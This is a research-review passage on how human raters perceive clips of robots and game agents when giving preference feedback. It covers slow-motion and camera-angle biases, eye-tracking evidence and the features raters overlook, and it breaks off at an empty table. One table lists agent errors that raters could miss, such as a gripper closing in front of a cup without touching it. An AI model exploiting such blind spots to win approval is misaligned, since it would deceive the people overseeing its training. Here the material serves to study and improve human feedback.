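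### Does slow motion make an action look more deliberate?

Caruso and colleagues found in 2016 that people judge a violent act as more intentional when they see it in slow motion. Their main evidence came from three experiments with surveillance footage of an alleged murder. They also simulated juries by drawing groups of 12 from the viewers, and the slow-motion juries were more than three times as likely to agree unanimously on first-degree murder, according to the University of Virginia. The researchers suggest that slow motion gives viewers the false impression that the person had more time to think.

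Telling viewers the playback speed did not noticeably reduce the effect of slow motion on their ratings of intent in *Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023). The study showed 102 viewers clips of four basketball fouls at full, half and quarter speed, and labelled the playback speed for only one group. Across all viewers, ratings of intent were slightly higher at quarter speed than at full speed, but not measurably higher at half speed. Viewers who saw the label gave lower ratings overall, but their ratings rose at quarter speed by about as much as the other group's.

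Viewers in the same experiment were clearly more likely to spot the foul at half speed than at full speed, but quarter speed gave no measurable improvement over half. Half speed could therefore be a good compromise for raters who have to catch brief events, though a larger experiment might find that it also makes actions look slightly more intentional.

*The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (2026) reports four newer experiments that used material closer to clips of simulated agents. Three showed animated stick figures committing sports fouls or attacking someone, and the fourth used real sports videos. In three of the four, including the one with real videos, viewers judged the actions as more intentional at slower playback speeds.

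Mather and Breivik did not find this bias in professionals. They showed 60 soccer incidents to 80 referees and assistant referees from the top two English divisions. The officials judged 54% of incidents deliberate at quarter speed and 56% in real time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slow motion made yellow-card offenses seem less severe and red-card offenses more severe.

This experiment did not isolate the effect of playback speed, because every clip lasted 6 seconds and the slow versions therefore showed only 1.5 seconds of play, leaving out much of the buildup. Slow motion can also affect experts' judgments. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz et al., 2018) found that referees were more likely to choose a severe penalty after watching in slow motion.

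Small changes of speed seem to matter less. In *Speed and contextual information of a crime-related video bias the responsibility judgments*, Ribatti, Lanciano and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people a 45-second video of an assault on a bus, played at speeds from 12% slower than normal to 12% faster. Speed had no overall effect on how intentional the attack seemed.

Most of the evidence therefore points to a modest effect at around quarter speed, at least among people who aren't professional referees. These experiments don't show which speed gives more accurate judgments, because researchers have no independent measure of what the person intended. When a rater compares two clips played at the same speed, the effect may partly cancel out. It is more of a concern when one clip plays more slowly, since the agent in that clip could look more purposeful just because of the playback speed.

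### Camera position and judged intent

Camera position can also change how deliberate an action looks. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared videos from body-worn cameras with videos that show the wearer from outside. Two of its eight experiments used a staged scene in which one person bumped into another, filmed with both kinds of camera at once. Viewers rated how intentional the bump was from 1 to 7. In a version with men, the average rating was 2.66 for the body camera and 3.25 for the outside camera. In a version with women, the averages were 2.79 and 3.58.

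Turner and colleagues considered two explanations for the effect of body-camera footage. One is that the wearer's body is mostly out of view, so viewers pay less attention to the wearer. The other is that viewers might take the wearer's side because they share the wearer's viewpoint, but asking viewers to take the wearer's perspective did not change the effect, and neither did the seriousness of the outcome.

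To test the second explanation, the researchers filmed obviously deliberate acts, such as kicking over a trash can. Viewers' ratings of intent averaged 6.40 for the outside camera and 4.97 for a body camera that didn't show the wearer. The body-camera average rose to 6.46 when the wearer's arms or feet were visible. Adding the wearer's name and photograph made almost no difference, so viewers seem to need to see the body moving.

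Clips of agents vary in the same way. Some show a robot from across the room, and others come from a camera on its head or wrist. Games can show a character from outside or from its own viewpoint. If the effect carries over, the same push could look deliberate in one view and accidental in the other, especially if the robot's arm is out of frame.

People who judge an action to be more intentional don't always judge it more harshly. In the last experiment, adults eligible for jury duty read a police report, and some also watched a video of the incident. Those who saw body-camera footage judged the officer's actions to be more intentional than did those who only read the report, but fewer of them wanted to charge the officer with assault (49% compared with 73%). Similarly, a rater who thinks a robot meant to push a bottle might prefer that clip or reject it, depending on what else they saw.

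### Which agent errors could get past a rater?

The last column of the table is inference, because none of these experiments used clips of agents.

| What the rater judges | How well people see it | What makes it harder | Agent error that could pass (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Detect differences of 4–7% between two moving things, but need about 9–18% with no reference | Slow movement, no reference, or recent slow motion | Both clips make the robot look faster than it is |
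| Acceleration | Speed must change by at least 25%, or more than double in some tests | Having to detect a gradual change without a steady movement to compare with | An arm gradually speeds up as it nears a person |
| Collisions | Accept a delay of about 60 milliseconds half the time | Spinning objects, or attention on the other object | A simulated robot gains extra speed from a faulty collision |
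| Jumps | Notice horizontal errors more easily than vertical ones | A less human-like body, and possibly no view of the preparation | A simulated robot rises or falls at an impossible speed |
| Changes in moving objects | Often miss changes in color, brightness, size or shape | Fast movement, crowding, or eyes that don't follow the object | A container leaks while the robot carries it |
| Contact and depth | See a gap much better from the side than along the line of sight | A single camera, or a clip that ends before the object moves | A gripper closes in front of a cup without touching it |
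| Intent | Have no correct answer to check against, and ratings change with the presentation | Quarter-speed playback, or an actor whose body is out of view | An accidental success looks deliberate |

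## Where do people look when they evaluate clips?

A rater watching the gripper has the best chance of noticing that it closed in front of a cup without touching it. Nobody appears to have published an eye-tracking study of people comparing clips of an agent to train a reward model. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who watched films, tried to spot AI-generated videos, chose between two images or monitored robots.

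### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker is a camera, usually mounted below the screen, that films a person's eyes and estimates where on the screen they are looking. The person first looks at a series of dots so that the software can match eye positions to known points. A basic tracker takes 60 measurements a second, or 90 during a 1.5-second clip. Some laboratory models take 1,000 a second.

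Software then sorts the measurements into fixations and *saccades*, the fast jumps between them. For example, *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within about one degree for at least a tenth of a second. From these data, researchers can work out how long someone looked at an object (the *dwell time*), how often they returned to it and how far their eyes traveled. Many trackers also measure pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort but also changes with brightness.

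These measurements had an average error of 0.76 degrees in the same experiment, or about 8 millimeters on a screen 60 centimeters away. If a gripper and a cup are 5 millimeters apart on the screen, a tracker like this can't reliably show which one the rater is looking at.

Moving objects cause another problem, because people's eyes glide along with an object they follow. Mital, Smith and colleagues (2010) explain in *Clustering of Gaze During Dynamic Scene Viewing is Predicted by Motion* that standard software cuts this glide into a series of false fixations ahead of or behind the object. They avoided this by recording gaze position on every frame. A study of raters watching a moving gripper would need a similar method.

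Even a perfect measurement of gaze shows only where the eyes were pointing. Viewers of the software tutorials looked at changed items for seconds without noticing the change. People can also pay attention to things they aren't looking at. *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking* reports that people tracking several moving dots often look at the space between them, though it also describes evidence that they look directly at the dots just as often. A rater looking between a robot's two hands may therefore be following both.

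Long looks are also hard to interpret. Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, reviewed 23 eye-tracking studies with 778 participants. Where the studies gave enough information to tell, longer viewing was more often associated with difficulty, uncertainty or checking than with liking. A rater who looks at a robot's hand for a long time may be admiring the grasp or trying to work out whether the robot grasped the object at all.

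### Motion and the center of the picture

Mital and colleagues tracked the eyes of 42 adults as they watched 26 videos, including advertisements, film trailers, news clips and time-lapse footage. The viewers' only task was to say how much they liked each one. The researchers measured features such as brightness, color, edges and motion where each person was looking, then compared them with the same features at other spots. Because people tend to look near the center of the screen, the researchers chose other spots that were just as likely to be near the center.

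Motion and flicker were better predictors of where people looked than any feature that still pictures also have. Motion also predicted when everyone looked at the same place, which researchers call *attentional synchrony*. Mital and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 20 adults watched clips from Hollywood films. For more than half of the viewing time, the viewers' gaze covered less than 12% of the screen.

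This doesn't prove that motion itself attracts the eye, since the things that move in a film are usually the people and objects that matter to the story. Mital and colleagues say that their data can't separate the two explanations. *Semantic content outweighs low-level saliency in determining children's and adults' fixation* found that meaning counts for more in movies. In clips of a robot arm, the moving part is often the part that matters, so raters may do well by following it. But they are more likely to overlook a fault involving something that stays still, such as a cup the robot should have picked up but didn't.

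People also tend to look at the middle of a picture earlier and more often than at its edges. This *center bias* exists only partly because photographers and filmmakers put their subject there. *Behavioral biases when viewing multiplexed scenes* describes an experiment in which viewers still favored the center of images whose content lay mostly to one side. According to *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display*, the bias follows the picture wherever it appears on the screen. If so, a rater watching two clips side by side will tend to look at the middle of each clip, not at the middle of the screen. A camera aimed at a robot's body could leave the gripper near the edge, where raters are less likely to look.

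A task can weaken these habits. Smith and Mital (2013), in *Attentional synchrony and the influence of viewing task on gaze behavior*, had people either watch videos of real places freely or work out quickly where each one was filmed. Viewers with the location task looked less at flickering areas and at the people on screen, and their gaze was less synchronized. The task took time to have an effect, though, and their first eye movements still went to the center, to motion and to people.

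That delay could matter a lot for short clips. Mital and colleagues cite experiments by Carmi and Itti in which eye-catching features influenced gaze most right after a cut to an unrelated scene, and their influence declined over the next 2.5 seconds. The robotics clips in the 2017 experiments lasted only 1.5 seconds, so a rater who sees such a clip once may still be looking at its most eye-catching features when it ends. However, Carmi and Itti told viewers to follow the main actors or actions, which may have strengthened the effect.

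### Following the event or looking for the fault

In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (February 2026), Shi, Jiang and colleagues had 40 people watch some videos for their content and others for signs of AI generation. They prepared 80 five-second videos, half real and half made by Google's Veo 3.1. The generated videos imitated the real ones, and none showed identifiable people. Each participant watched 20 videos normally and described each one in a sentence. After a break, they watched 20 others and said whether each was real or generated.

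One generated video shows a burning stick bursting a balloon. The same picture includes a rotating device on which one stick turns into two, an error by the video generator. When people watched normally, they looked mostly at the bursting balloon and then at the remains on the table. Those looking for signs of AI spread their gaze more widely and looked more at the faulty stick.

Raters of agent clips usually have a task between these two. The 2017 instructions were to choose the clip in which better things happen. This encourages raters to follow the event and may leave them less time to look for faults elsewhere.

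The balloon is a single example the researchers picked out, but their measurements across the generated videos are consistent with it. When people were looking for signs of AI, their fixations were shorter and their eyes made longer jumps than during normal viewing. Everyone did the normal viewing first, however, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference.

The participants were right about 66.4% of the videos on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better on videos of physics demonstrations (70.8%) than on professional footage of subjects such as wildlife, food and sports (62.0%).

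In another of the researchers' examples, an orange ball rolls quickly across the picture while a tennis ball slowly changes from green to brown. People who thought this video was real had spent more of their time looking at things other than the tennis ball, which seems to be why they missed the color change.

Viewers made more fixations on generated videos that they mistook for real ones than on those they correctly identified as generated. Shi and colleagues suggest that people kept searching for a fault until they gave up and called the video real.

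### What changes on a second viewing?

In October 2026 the group published a larger study, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), with 90 participants and 438 videos. Participants knew that some videos were generated, and they watched each one twice before answering. The results on how gaze changed between viewings come from the first 40 participants, who watched 78 of the videos and were right 78.4% of the time.

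The researchers turned each viewing into a map of where the person had looked, giving more weight to longer fixations. They compared this map with one from SalFoM, a program that predicts where people will look in a video when they have no particular task. They measured the match in several ways, including the correlation between the two maps, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

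The average correlation between predicted salience and where people looked fell from 0.600 on the first viewing to 0.547 on the second for generated videos, and from 0.591 to 0.525 for real videos. People therefore followed the predicted salience slightly more closely the first time, but it still predicted much of where they looked on the second viewing.

One of the generated videos shows a dispenser pouring juice into a glass. On the first viewing, people looked mainly at the moving stream. On the second, they looked more at the liquid level, which incorrectly stayed constant while the juice poured.

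Shi and colleagues think that viewers searched for errors on the second viewing. The juice video fits this explanation, but people who have already seen the main event may also look elsewhere because they know what will happen. To separate these explanations, researchers would need another group who watched everything twice with no errors to find.

The salience program may be a weak point because its developers trained it on ordinary videos. *Limits of Visual Saliency Models for AI-Generated Videos* (2026) tested four other programs on the gaze of 13 people who watched 72 generated videos and rated their quality. By most measures, the programs predicted gaze poorly. But poor predictions for generated videos can't easily explain the change between viewings, because Shi and colleagues also found that change for real videos.

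The 13 viewers agreed about where to look. One person's gaze predicted the others' with a score of 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If raters of agent clips agree this closely about where to look, adding more raters won't do much to catch a fault in a place none of them look.

The other 50 people in the October study watched videos from five more generators and rated how real the generated ones looked. The researchers tried to predict from gaze alone whether a video's average rating was above the middle of the scale. They were right 71.7% of the time with about eight viewers per video but 56% with one viewer, barely better than the 55% they could get by always giving the more common answer. Preference data often come from a single rater per pair, and one person's gaze may reveal little about a single clip.

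### Do people watch real and generated videos differently?

The results of the two studies by Shi and colleagues seem to conflict on whether people look at real and generated videos differently. In February they found almost no difference in gaze, but in October they found several. On generated videos, people's eyes made shorter jumps and traveled a shorter distance, and the places they looked were more similar across the two viewings. The designs of the studies differed in several ways.

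| | February 2026 | October 2026, first 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Describe 20 videos, then judge 20 others | Judge 20 videos |
| Viewings before judging | One | Two |
| Videos | Half physics demonstrations, half professional footage | Physics demonstrations only |
| Gaze measures | Fixations, jumps, distance traveled and pupil size | Fixations, jumps, distance traveled and maps of where people looked |
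| Comparison of real and generated videos | Each person's results for the two kinds of video | The two versions of each scene |
| Correct judgments | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Differences found between real and generated videos | Wider pupils for generated videos, only when judging | Shorter jumps and distances, and more similar gaze on both viewings |

One of the October findings required a second viewing because it measured how similar the two viewings were. The second viewing can't explain the whole disagreement, because people's eye movements already differed between real and generated videos on the first viewing.

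The method of comparison may have mattered more. How far people's eyes move depends heavily on what is in the scene. A wildlife video may have one animal in the middle, while a physics demonstration may have objects all over a table. The journal version, *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes* (2026), makes clear that in February each person saw different scenes in the real and generated videos. Differences between scenes could have hidden a small effect. In October the researchers compared the real and generated versions of the same scene, which removes much of this variation.

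Viewers' beliefs are another possible explanation. In February, gaze depended more on whether people thought a video was real than on whether it was. In October, people were right more often, so a difference due to belief would also look like a difference between real and generated videos. But most of the October differences appeared whether the researchers grouped the videos by what viewers believed or by whether they were real.

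The October study also made many more comparisons, so it was more likely to find a difference by chance. But the eight measures of similarity between the two viewings all pointed in the same direction. Neither study varied the design features one at a time, so it isn't clear which feature accounts for the disagreement.

### Choosing between two images

Raters of agent clips usually compare two options, which the participants in these video studies did not do. Papadopoulos and colleagues did study comparisons, although with still images. They showed 30 people a written prompt and two AI-generated images side by side, and each person made 60 choices. People chose with the left and right arrow keys, as the raters did in 2017, then reported low, medium or high confidence. They had no list of criteria and no time limit, and took 11 seconds on average.

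For most of the last four seconds before the keypress, people divided their gaze about equally between the images. About one second before it, their gaze began to shift toward the image they would choose. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. Researchers call this shift the *gaze cascade* and had already found it in other kinds of choices.

The last image a person looked at alone predicted their choice 76% of the time. The other gaze measures predicted it 68% of the time. The image people looked at first did not predict their choice.

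The gaze cascade was about the same whether people felt confident or not, but they switched between the images more often when they were unsure (0.38 times per second, compared with 0.31 when they were confident). That is a difference of less than one switch in an 11-second trial. Predicting whether someone would report high confidence from the number of switches was 66.1% accurate, compared with 58.1% using response time and 55% from always guessing the more common answer.

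A careful choice and a near-guess produce the same label. If switching also reveals doubt in raters of agent clips, researchers could use it to find the less reliable labels.

Raters who switch between two clips playing side by side can miss events, because each clip keeps playing while they watch the other. Still images don't have this problem, since they don't change while the viewer looks away. A rater who checks the right-hand clip for half a second could miss a stumble in the left-hand one. An unsure rater would switch more often and so miss more. When the clips play one after the other, raters can't switch between them without replaying them.

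Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded which image people looked at but did not analyze which parts of it. Their results therefore can't show whether people looked at the flaws in an image they rejected or overlooked the flaws in one they chose.

### Does looking at something make people prefer it?

The gaze cascade has at least two possible explanations. Looking at an option may make people like it more, which makes them look at it more. Or people may form a preference first and then look at the option they prefer, perhaps to check it before pressing the key.

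Papadopoulos and colleagues cite work on both sides of this question. A 2003 paper by Shimojo and colleagues, one of the original studies of the gaze cascade, concluded that gaze both reflects preference and influences it. In 2008 Armel, Beaumel and Rangel influenced simple choices by changing how much attention people paid to each option. Such an experiment is better evidence of causation than a recording of people looking freely. It shows that attention can affect some choices, but not that it produces most of the gaze cascade.

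The image experiment can't show whether attention affects choice, because the researchers did not control where people looked. The first look doesn't predict the choice, which is evidence against the simplest causal explanation, in which an early advantage in attention keeps growing. Attention could still have a smaller effect later in the trial.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also report that people looked longer at the image they chose, 2.30 seconds compared with 2.13 for the other, and take this as a sign that the preference develops throughout the trial. But the totals appear to include the final second, when gaze shifted from an even split to 80% on the chosen image, and that shift alone could account for the difference. If the shift was steady and people looked only at the images during that second, the chosen one would have gained about 0.3 seconds on the other, more than the whole difference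 of 0.17 seconds.

Suppose two robots do a task equally well, but one waves its arm about. If looking at a clip makes raters like it more, they may favor the waving robot because it holds their gaze. If raters only look more at what they already prefer, holding their gaze won't make them choose that robot more often, though the waving could still distract them from a fault. Researchers could test whether looking increases liking by randomly drawing raters' eyes to one clip, for example with a brief flash beside it, and checking whether they choose that clip more often.

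### Where people look when they watch robots

Researchers in robot learning have recorded plenty of gaze data, but mostly from people who were controlling something. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) describes recordings of drivers, people playing Atari games and people demonstrating tasks to robots. It also describes an earlier study that used gaze to help learn a reward, but the gaze came from people teaching a robot directly, not comparing two clips. *GazeAct* (2026) added recordings from people operating robots by remote control. Some reward models for text also use gaze data, including the one in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026).

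Where a robot's operator looks is a poor guide to where a rater looks. The operator has to look ahead to the next thing the robot will touch, but a rater doesn't need to and may look at whatever is moving now.

Holm, Häikiö and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Movements during Dynamic Scene Viewing are Affected by Visual Attention Skills*, tracked the eyes of 38 people who rarely played games as they watched recordings of a first-person shooter. The viewers' scores on separate tests of visual attention, including multiple-object tracking, were related to how often and how far they moved their eyes, and how close to the center they looked. Raters with similar gaming experience could therefore take in different things from the same clip, although the viewers in this study did not have to judge how well the player was doing.

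The closest case for robots is a monitoring study by Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*. Twelve people watched eight minutes of recordings of two robots working at the same time in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. Each robot was shown in three views, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper, so participants had six videos to follow, as many as the expert in the 2026 humanoid experiment.

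People did not divide their gaze evenly among the six views, but concentrated on a few of them. To find out what made them look from one robot to the other, Zhou and colleagues calculated a score for each kind of activity:

$$\text{attraction score} = \frac{\text{share of looks toward a robot that is doing the activity}}{\text{share of time the activity takes up}}$$

For example, if robots spend 10% of the time grasping things but grasping attracts 20% of the looks, it has a score of 2. A score of 1 means that an activity attracts looks in proportion to its duration.

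Precise arm and gripper movements scored above 1, as did actions with a clear goal. Driving around and standing idle scored below 1. Driving moves the whole robot, so the amount of movement alone can't explain where people looked. If raters watch the same way, they may be looking at one robot's careful grasp when the other drives into a chair.

The 12 participants only partly agreed in how they ranked the actions that attracted them. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), agreement was 0.24 across all 12 and between 0.54 and 0.70 among the four people who watched each setting. Even within a group, each person saw a different stretch of video. Participants also had to speak to the robots, which may have changed where they looked.

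Nobody asked the participants which robot was doing better, so the study can't link where they looked to a judgment of the robots. After replaying their own eye movements, the participants tried to explain why they had looked from one view to another. Most could give a reason, but several weren't sure whether they remembered it or had made it up afterward.

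## Which features do raters report using, and which do they overlook?

Eye tracking shows where people look, but a rater who looks at a robot's gripper could be judging its speed, its grip or its distance from a bottle. The simplest way to find out is to ask, and researchers have done so with people who compared videos of a robot arm and with people who compared videos of a game character. The answers are useful only if raters know why they made their choices.

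### What people look for when a robot moves a can

For *FARPLS* (2024), Lyu, Das and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had just compared 36 pairs of clips. Each clip showed a simulated robot arm picking up one of six cans from a table and putting it in a bin. The interface imitated the one from the 2017 experiments, but participants took about 26 seconds per pair, compared with 3 to 5 seconds in 2017. The participants were aged 19 to 28, and most knew little about robotics.

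Participants first watched a recording of their own screen and described what they had been thinking. The researchers then asked what else might matter and showed them a list of criteria from earlier research. Participants may therefore have discussed some features only because of this prompting.

The researchers sorted the features into three criteria: safety, efficiency and task quality. All 12 participants named safety or efficiency as their top priority. They gave task quality less recognition as a criterion, but often talked about it while watching their recordings. Six mentioned smoothness, five the can's orientation, and five how the gripper approached it. Raters' stated priorities can evidently leave out features they were paying attention to a few minutes earlier.

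Four participants said they would ignore some of the specialized measures that engineers use, because they found them hard to interpret or unimportant. One of them didn't care about the arm's tilt as long as the can was safe and the robot finished in a reasonable time. A reward model trained on this person's choices won't learn that tilt matters, even if it matters to an engineer.

Criteria also changed during the session. One participant first thought the robot must not knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up afterward. After he saw the robot push a can over and grab it anyway, he changed how much weight he gave to collisions. His early and late answers followed different rules, but a reward model would be fit to them as if they followed the same one.

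Eight of the 12 raters knew too little about what the robot might do to set criteria that would cover every new situation. Some also had trouble judging features such as path length because they didn't know what range to expect. These problems could be worse during training, when the agent keeps changing. Torne and colleagues had raters name their own criteria, and they note that these criteria can shift from coarse qualities to fine details as a robot improves.

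### What the videos hide

Participants in Lyu and colleagues' study said they would consider contact force and power use if they had that information, but the videos showed neither. A gripper that squeezes a can too hard looks much like one that holds it gently, unless the can bends.

One participant also missed a minor collision between a can and the table, although it was visible. All 12 preferred to watch from the front, but the researchers later chose a different camera view as the best for showing collisions, which were part of the safety that participants cared about.

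In a second study, 21 new people compared 105 pairs of plain videos, while another 21 used an interface that pointed out features. Afterward the researchers explained 11 features to the plain-video group and asked each person which ones they had noticed.

| Criterion | Feature | People who overlooked it, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions | 0 |
| Safety | Distance, such as from the can to the table's edge | 2 |
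| Safety | Contact force | 14 |
| Efficiency | Speed | 7 |
| Efficiency | Path length | 6 |
| Efficiency | Time taken | 6 |
| Efficiency | Power use | 18 |
| Task quality | Smoothness of speed | 7 |
| Task quality | Smoothness of path | 2 |
| Task quality | Orientation of the gripper and can | 8 |
| Task quality | Position of the grasp | 7 |

The zero for collisions means that all 21 people said they had noticed that collisions varied between clips. The participant who missed the can touching the table could also have said this, so the zero doesn't show that people saw every collision.

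Some of the other answers are harder to believe. Seven people said they had noticed contact force and three said power use, although the videos showed neither. They may have guessed these from the movement, for example by assuming that an arm that swings farther uses more power. Or they may have said yes because an interviewer asked.

With only 21 people, the differences between counts of 6, 7 and 8 are too small to mean anything. Although none of the 21 overlooked collisions, about 16% of all such raters could still do so.

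The robot also succeeded in every clip in this second study, so the results can't show how much weight raters give to success. Success is probably the first thing they would look for in clips of an agent that is still learning.

The plain-video group had little idea how much they were missing. When asked whether they might have overlooked important details, they answered 4 on average, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

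### Which player is human?

The other large set of reasons comes from people who judged whether a game character moved like a person. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) recruited 192 crowdworkers, who each watched six pairs of videos of a character running to a target in a 3D game. In each pair, a person controlled one character and an AI agent the other. The crowdworkers chose the video that "navigates more like a human would in the real world", explained why, and said how certain they were. They could pause and replay the videos, and the researchers paid a bonus for good answers.

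The experiment extended one from *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021), in which 60 company employees judged two agents. They correctly picked the human player 84% of the time against one agent and 77% against the other.

Milani and colleagues tested both agents again and added a third. They had noticed that the older agents swung the camera wildly, turned suddenly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. They trained the third agent with penalties for these faults and let it turn by smaller angles. All three agents learned to reach the target in about 12 seconds on average, so differences in skill were unlikely to affect how raters judged them.

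Against each of the older agents, the median judge picked the human player in five of the six pairs, an accuracy of 0.83. Against the third agent, the median fell to three, or 0.50, the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the faults influenced people's choices, because it doesn't rely on anyone explaining their reasons. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which fault mattered most.

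Two of the researchers then sorted 395 written reasons from people who had judged the third agent or one of the older ones. The most common reasons concerned smoothness, response to the surroundings (such as staying on a path) and whether the character seemed to have a goal. About 40% of the reasons for calling a character human-like concerned smoothness, as did about 49% of the reasons for calling one not human-like.

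Judges gave similar reasons whichever agent they saw, even though those reasons were no longer useful for judging the third agent. Looking for the jerkier character works only if the AI agent moves more jerkily.

Judges who were right more than 80% of the time mentioned smoothness about as often as less accurate judges did. However, they more often took smooth movement as a sign of a person, while the less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of AI. Milani and colleagues suggest that the less accurate judges expected an AI agent to move more perfectly than a person.

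The clips themselves could explain some of this difference. The researchers seem to have grouped judges by accuracy without separating the two agents, and accuracy was much lower against the third, smoother one. The less accurate group would then be mostly people who had watched that agent.

If raters do disagree in this way, their combined choices can hide a feature that all of them use. Suppose half prefer the smoother clip and half prefer the rougher one, with equal strength. Their choices cancel out, and the reward model gives smoothness no weight.

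Experience with action games, or with this game in particular, did not predict accuracy. The researchers think this is because everyone knows what walking and running look like. They expect experience to matter more in the full game, where judges would also have to understand combat and tactics.

### "Human-like" does not mean "better"

These results show what people associate with human movement, which may not be what they want from an agent. One judge thought a character was human because it bumped into a wall, calling this "something humans do when they get distracted". A judge comparing robots for safety would count the same bump against a robot.

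Judges also understood the question in different ways. It asked about the real world, but when Milani and colleagues checked 53 answers, they found only 2 that were clearly about real-world movement and 11 that were about how people control characters in a game. They couldn't tell which the other 40 were about.

The features that people say matter can also change with the task. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, a 2026 study of robot handwriting, 21 people rated how much different factors had influenced their judgments of human-likeness. The average ratings were 3.7 out of 5 for positioning, 3.6 for the sequence of movements, 3.5 for applied force and 2.8 for speed. The first three are too close to rank with so few people, but speed seems to have mattered least. People watching the robot move cans, however, included speed in one of their two main criteria.

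Raters' answers to the same question can depend on what else they have watched. In a study by Devlin and colleagues, two groups compared the same two agents. One group judged a particular agent more human-like 78% of the time, while the other did so 62% of the time. The groups had seen different agents in their comparisons with human players, which the researchers suggest may have influenced their judgments.

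### Do people know why they chose?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their own judgments. When asked for a reason, people offer a theory about what probably influenced them. The theory may be right, but it is likely to be wrong when the real influence isn't obvious. A rater who says they chose a clip because "it was safer" may be giving a sensible reason without knowing whether it was the actual one.

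Newer experiments suggest people can know more than this. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies. Each option listed nine attributes, such as size or kitchen quality for a home. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights calculated from the choices.

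The average correlation was 0.80 in one experiment with homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for movies, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People were also more accurate about their own weights than observers who had seen all their choices, so they seem to have known something about their reasons that they couldn't have worked out from their choices alone.

The agreement is partly due to people who used a single attribute, which is easy to report. They made up about half of the participants in the experiments with homes. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

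Parents choosing between schools were less accurate about how much each attribute influenced their choices. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the weights calculated from parents' choices correlated on average only 0.39 with the importance they said each attribute had. If parents had followed their stated weights, about 16% of their choices would have been different.

In the studies of homes, movies and schools, participants had the attributes listed in front of them. A rater watching a clip has to notice them, and so can miss a collision despite knowing exactly how much collisions matter to them.

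Jangir and colleagues also found that people who compared robot videos chose more accurately when they had to explain their choices. Raters who only press a key may therefore look less carefully than the people in *Navigates Like Me*, who had to write an explanation every time.

### When a true reason hides the feature behind it

Raters can describe their impressions correctly without identifying what caused them. The best evidence comes from ratings of chatbots' text answers rather than clips. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities, such as being factual or helpful, mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers.

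Length was more strongly linked to the ratings than any other feature the researchers measured, although the survey never asked about it. After the researchers adjusted for other features, an answer one standard deviation longer than another answer to the same prompt scored about 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale.

Participants also explained why they preferred their favorite answer. Their reasons were associated with how good they thought the answer was on the quality they named (standardized association 0.55), but barely with the text feature meant to capture that quality (0.03). People also tended to see longer answers as more factual, so someone who chose an answer "because it was factual" could be accurately describing their impression without realizing that the answer's length had contributed to it.

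A rater who says a robot was "more careful" may be responding to how slowly it moved. A reward model that gives slower movement higher scores would then be consistent with both the rater's choices and the stated reason, even if the slower robot was no more careful.

The text results may make raters' reasons look more reliable than they are. Participants rated the answer's qualities and their own reasons together after the conversation, in similar words, which could explain some of the agreement between the two.

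People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but their general priorities did not reliably predict how much weight they gave it. If raters of clips are similar, a specific comment such as "the arm moved too fast near the cup" should be more useful for predicting their ratings than a general preference for safety.

### Checking reasons against choices between clips

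The closest test with robot clips is in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), where 12 people compared simulated clips of a robot arm carrying coffee. The researchers told everyone the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from both the laptop and the person. In some conditions, the software also named one feature to focus on, such as the distance to the laptop. After ten comparisons, the reward calculated from people's choices was significantly closer to the intended one when they had this hint.

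Without help, people may not have given all four goals their proper weight, even though they knew them. But after the hint, the software also did its calculation as if the rater had considered only the named feature. That could have improved the result even if the rater's attention hadn't changed.

The researchers' simulations count against that second explanation. Their simulated raters considered every feature unless the researchers programmed them to focus on some. In those tests, naming the features gave no lasting advantage, and with the standard method it eventually made the reward worse. Real people benefited more, which suggests that they had been neglecting something.

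Merker and colleagues did not ask raters how much weight they gave each feature, so their experiment can't show whether raters knew what they were neglecting. A direct test would ask raters for their reasons and compare these with weights calculated from their choices between clips. Lyu and colleagues collected much of the data this would require, including 11 measured features for each clip, at least 105 choices per person and an interview. They did not train a reward model on the choices because they thought they had too little data.

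Such a test would need care, because a model can predict people's choices without using the features they use. Devlin and colleagues trained programs to tell human players from AI agents using only the character's position over time. These programs matched the majority of human judges 85% of the time, although the judges had watched videos instead of seeing the coordinates. Similarly, a model based on speed could predict the choices of raters who care about smoothness if slower clips are usually smoother.

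### Sorting the features

The table combines the interviews with the other evidence. It applies best to raters who watch a robot arm complete a simple task.

| How raters treat the feature | Features | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
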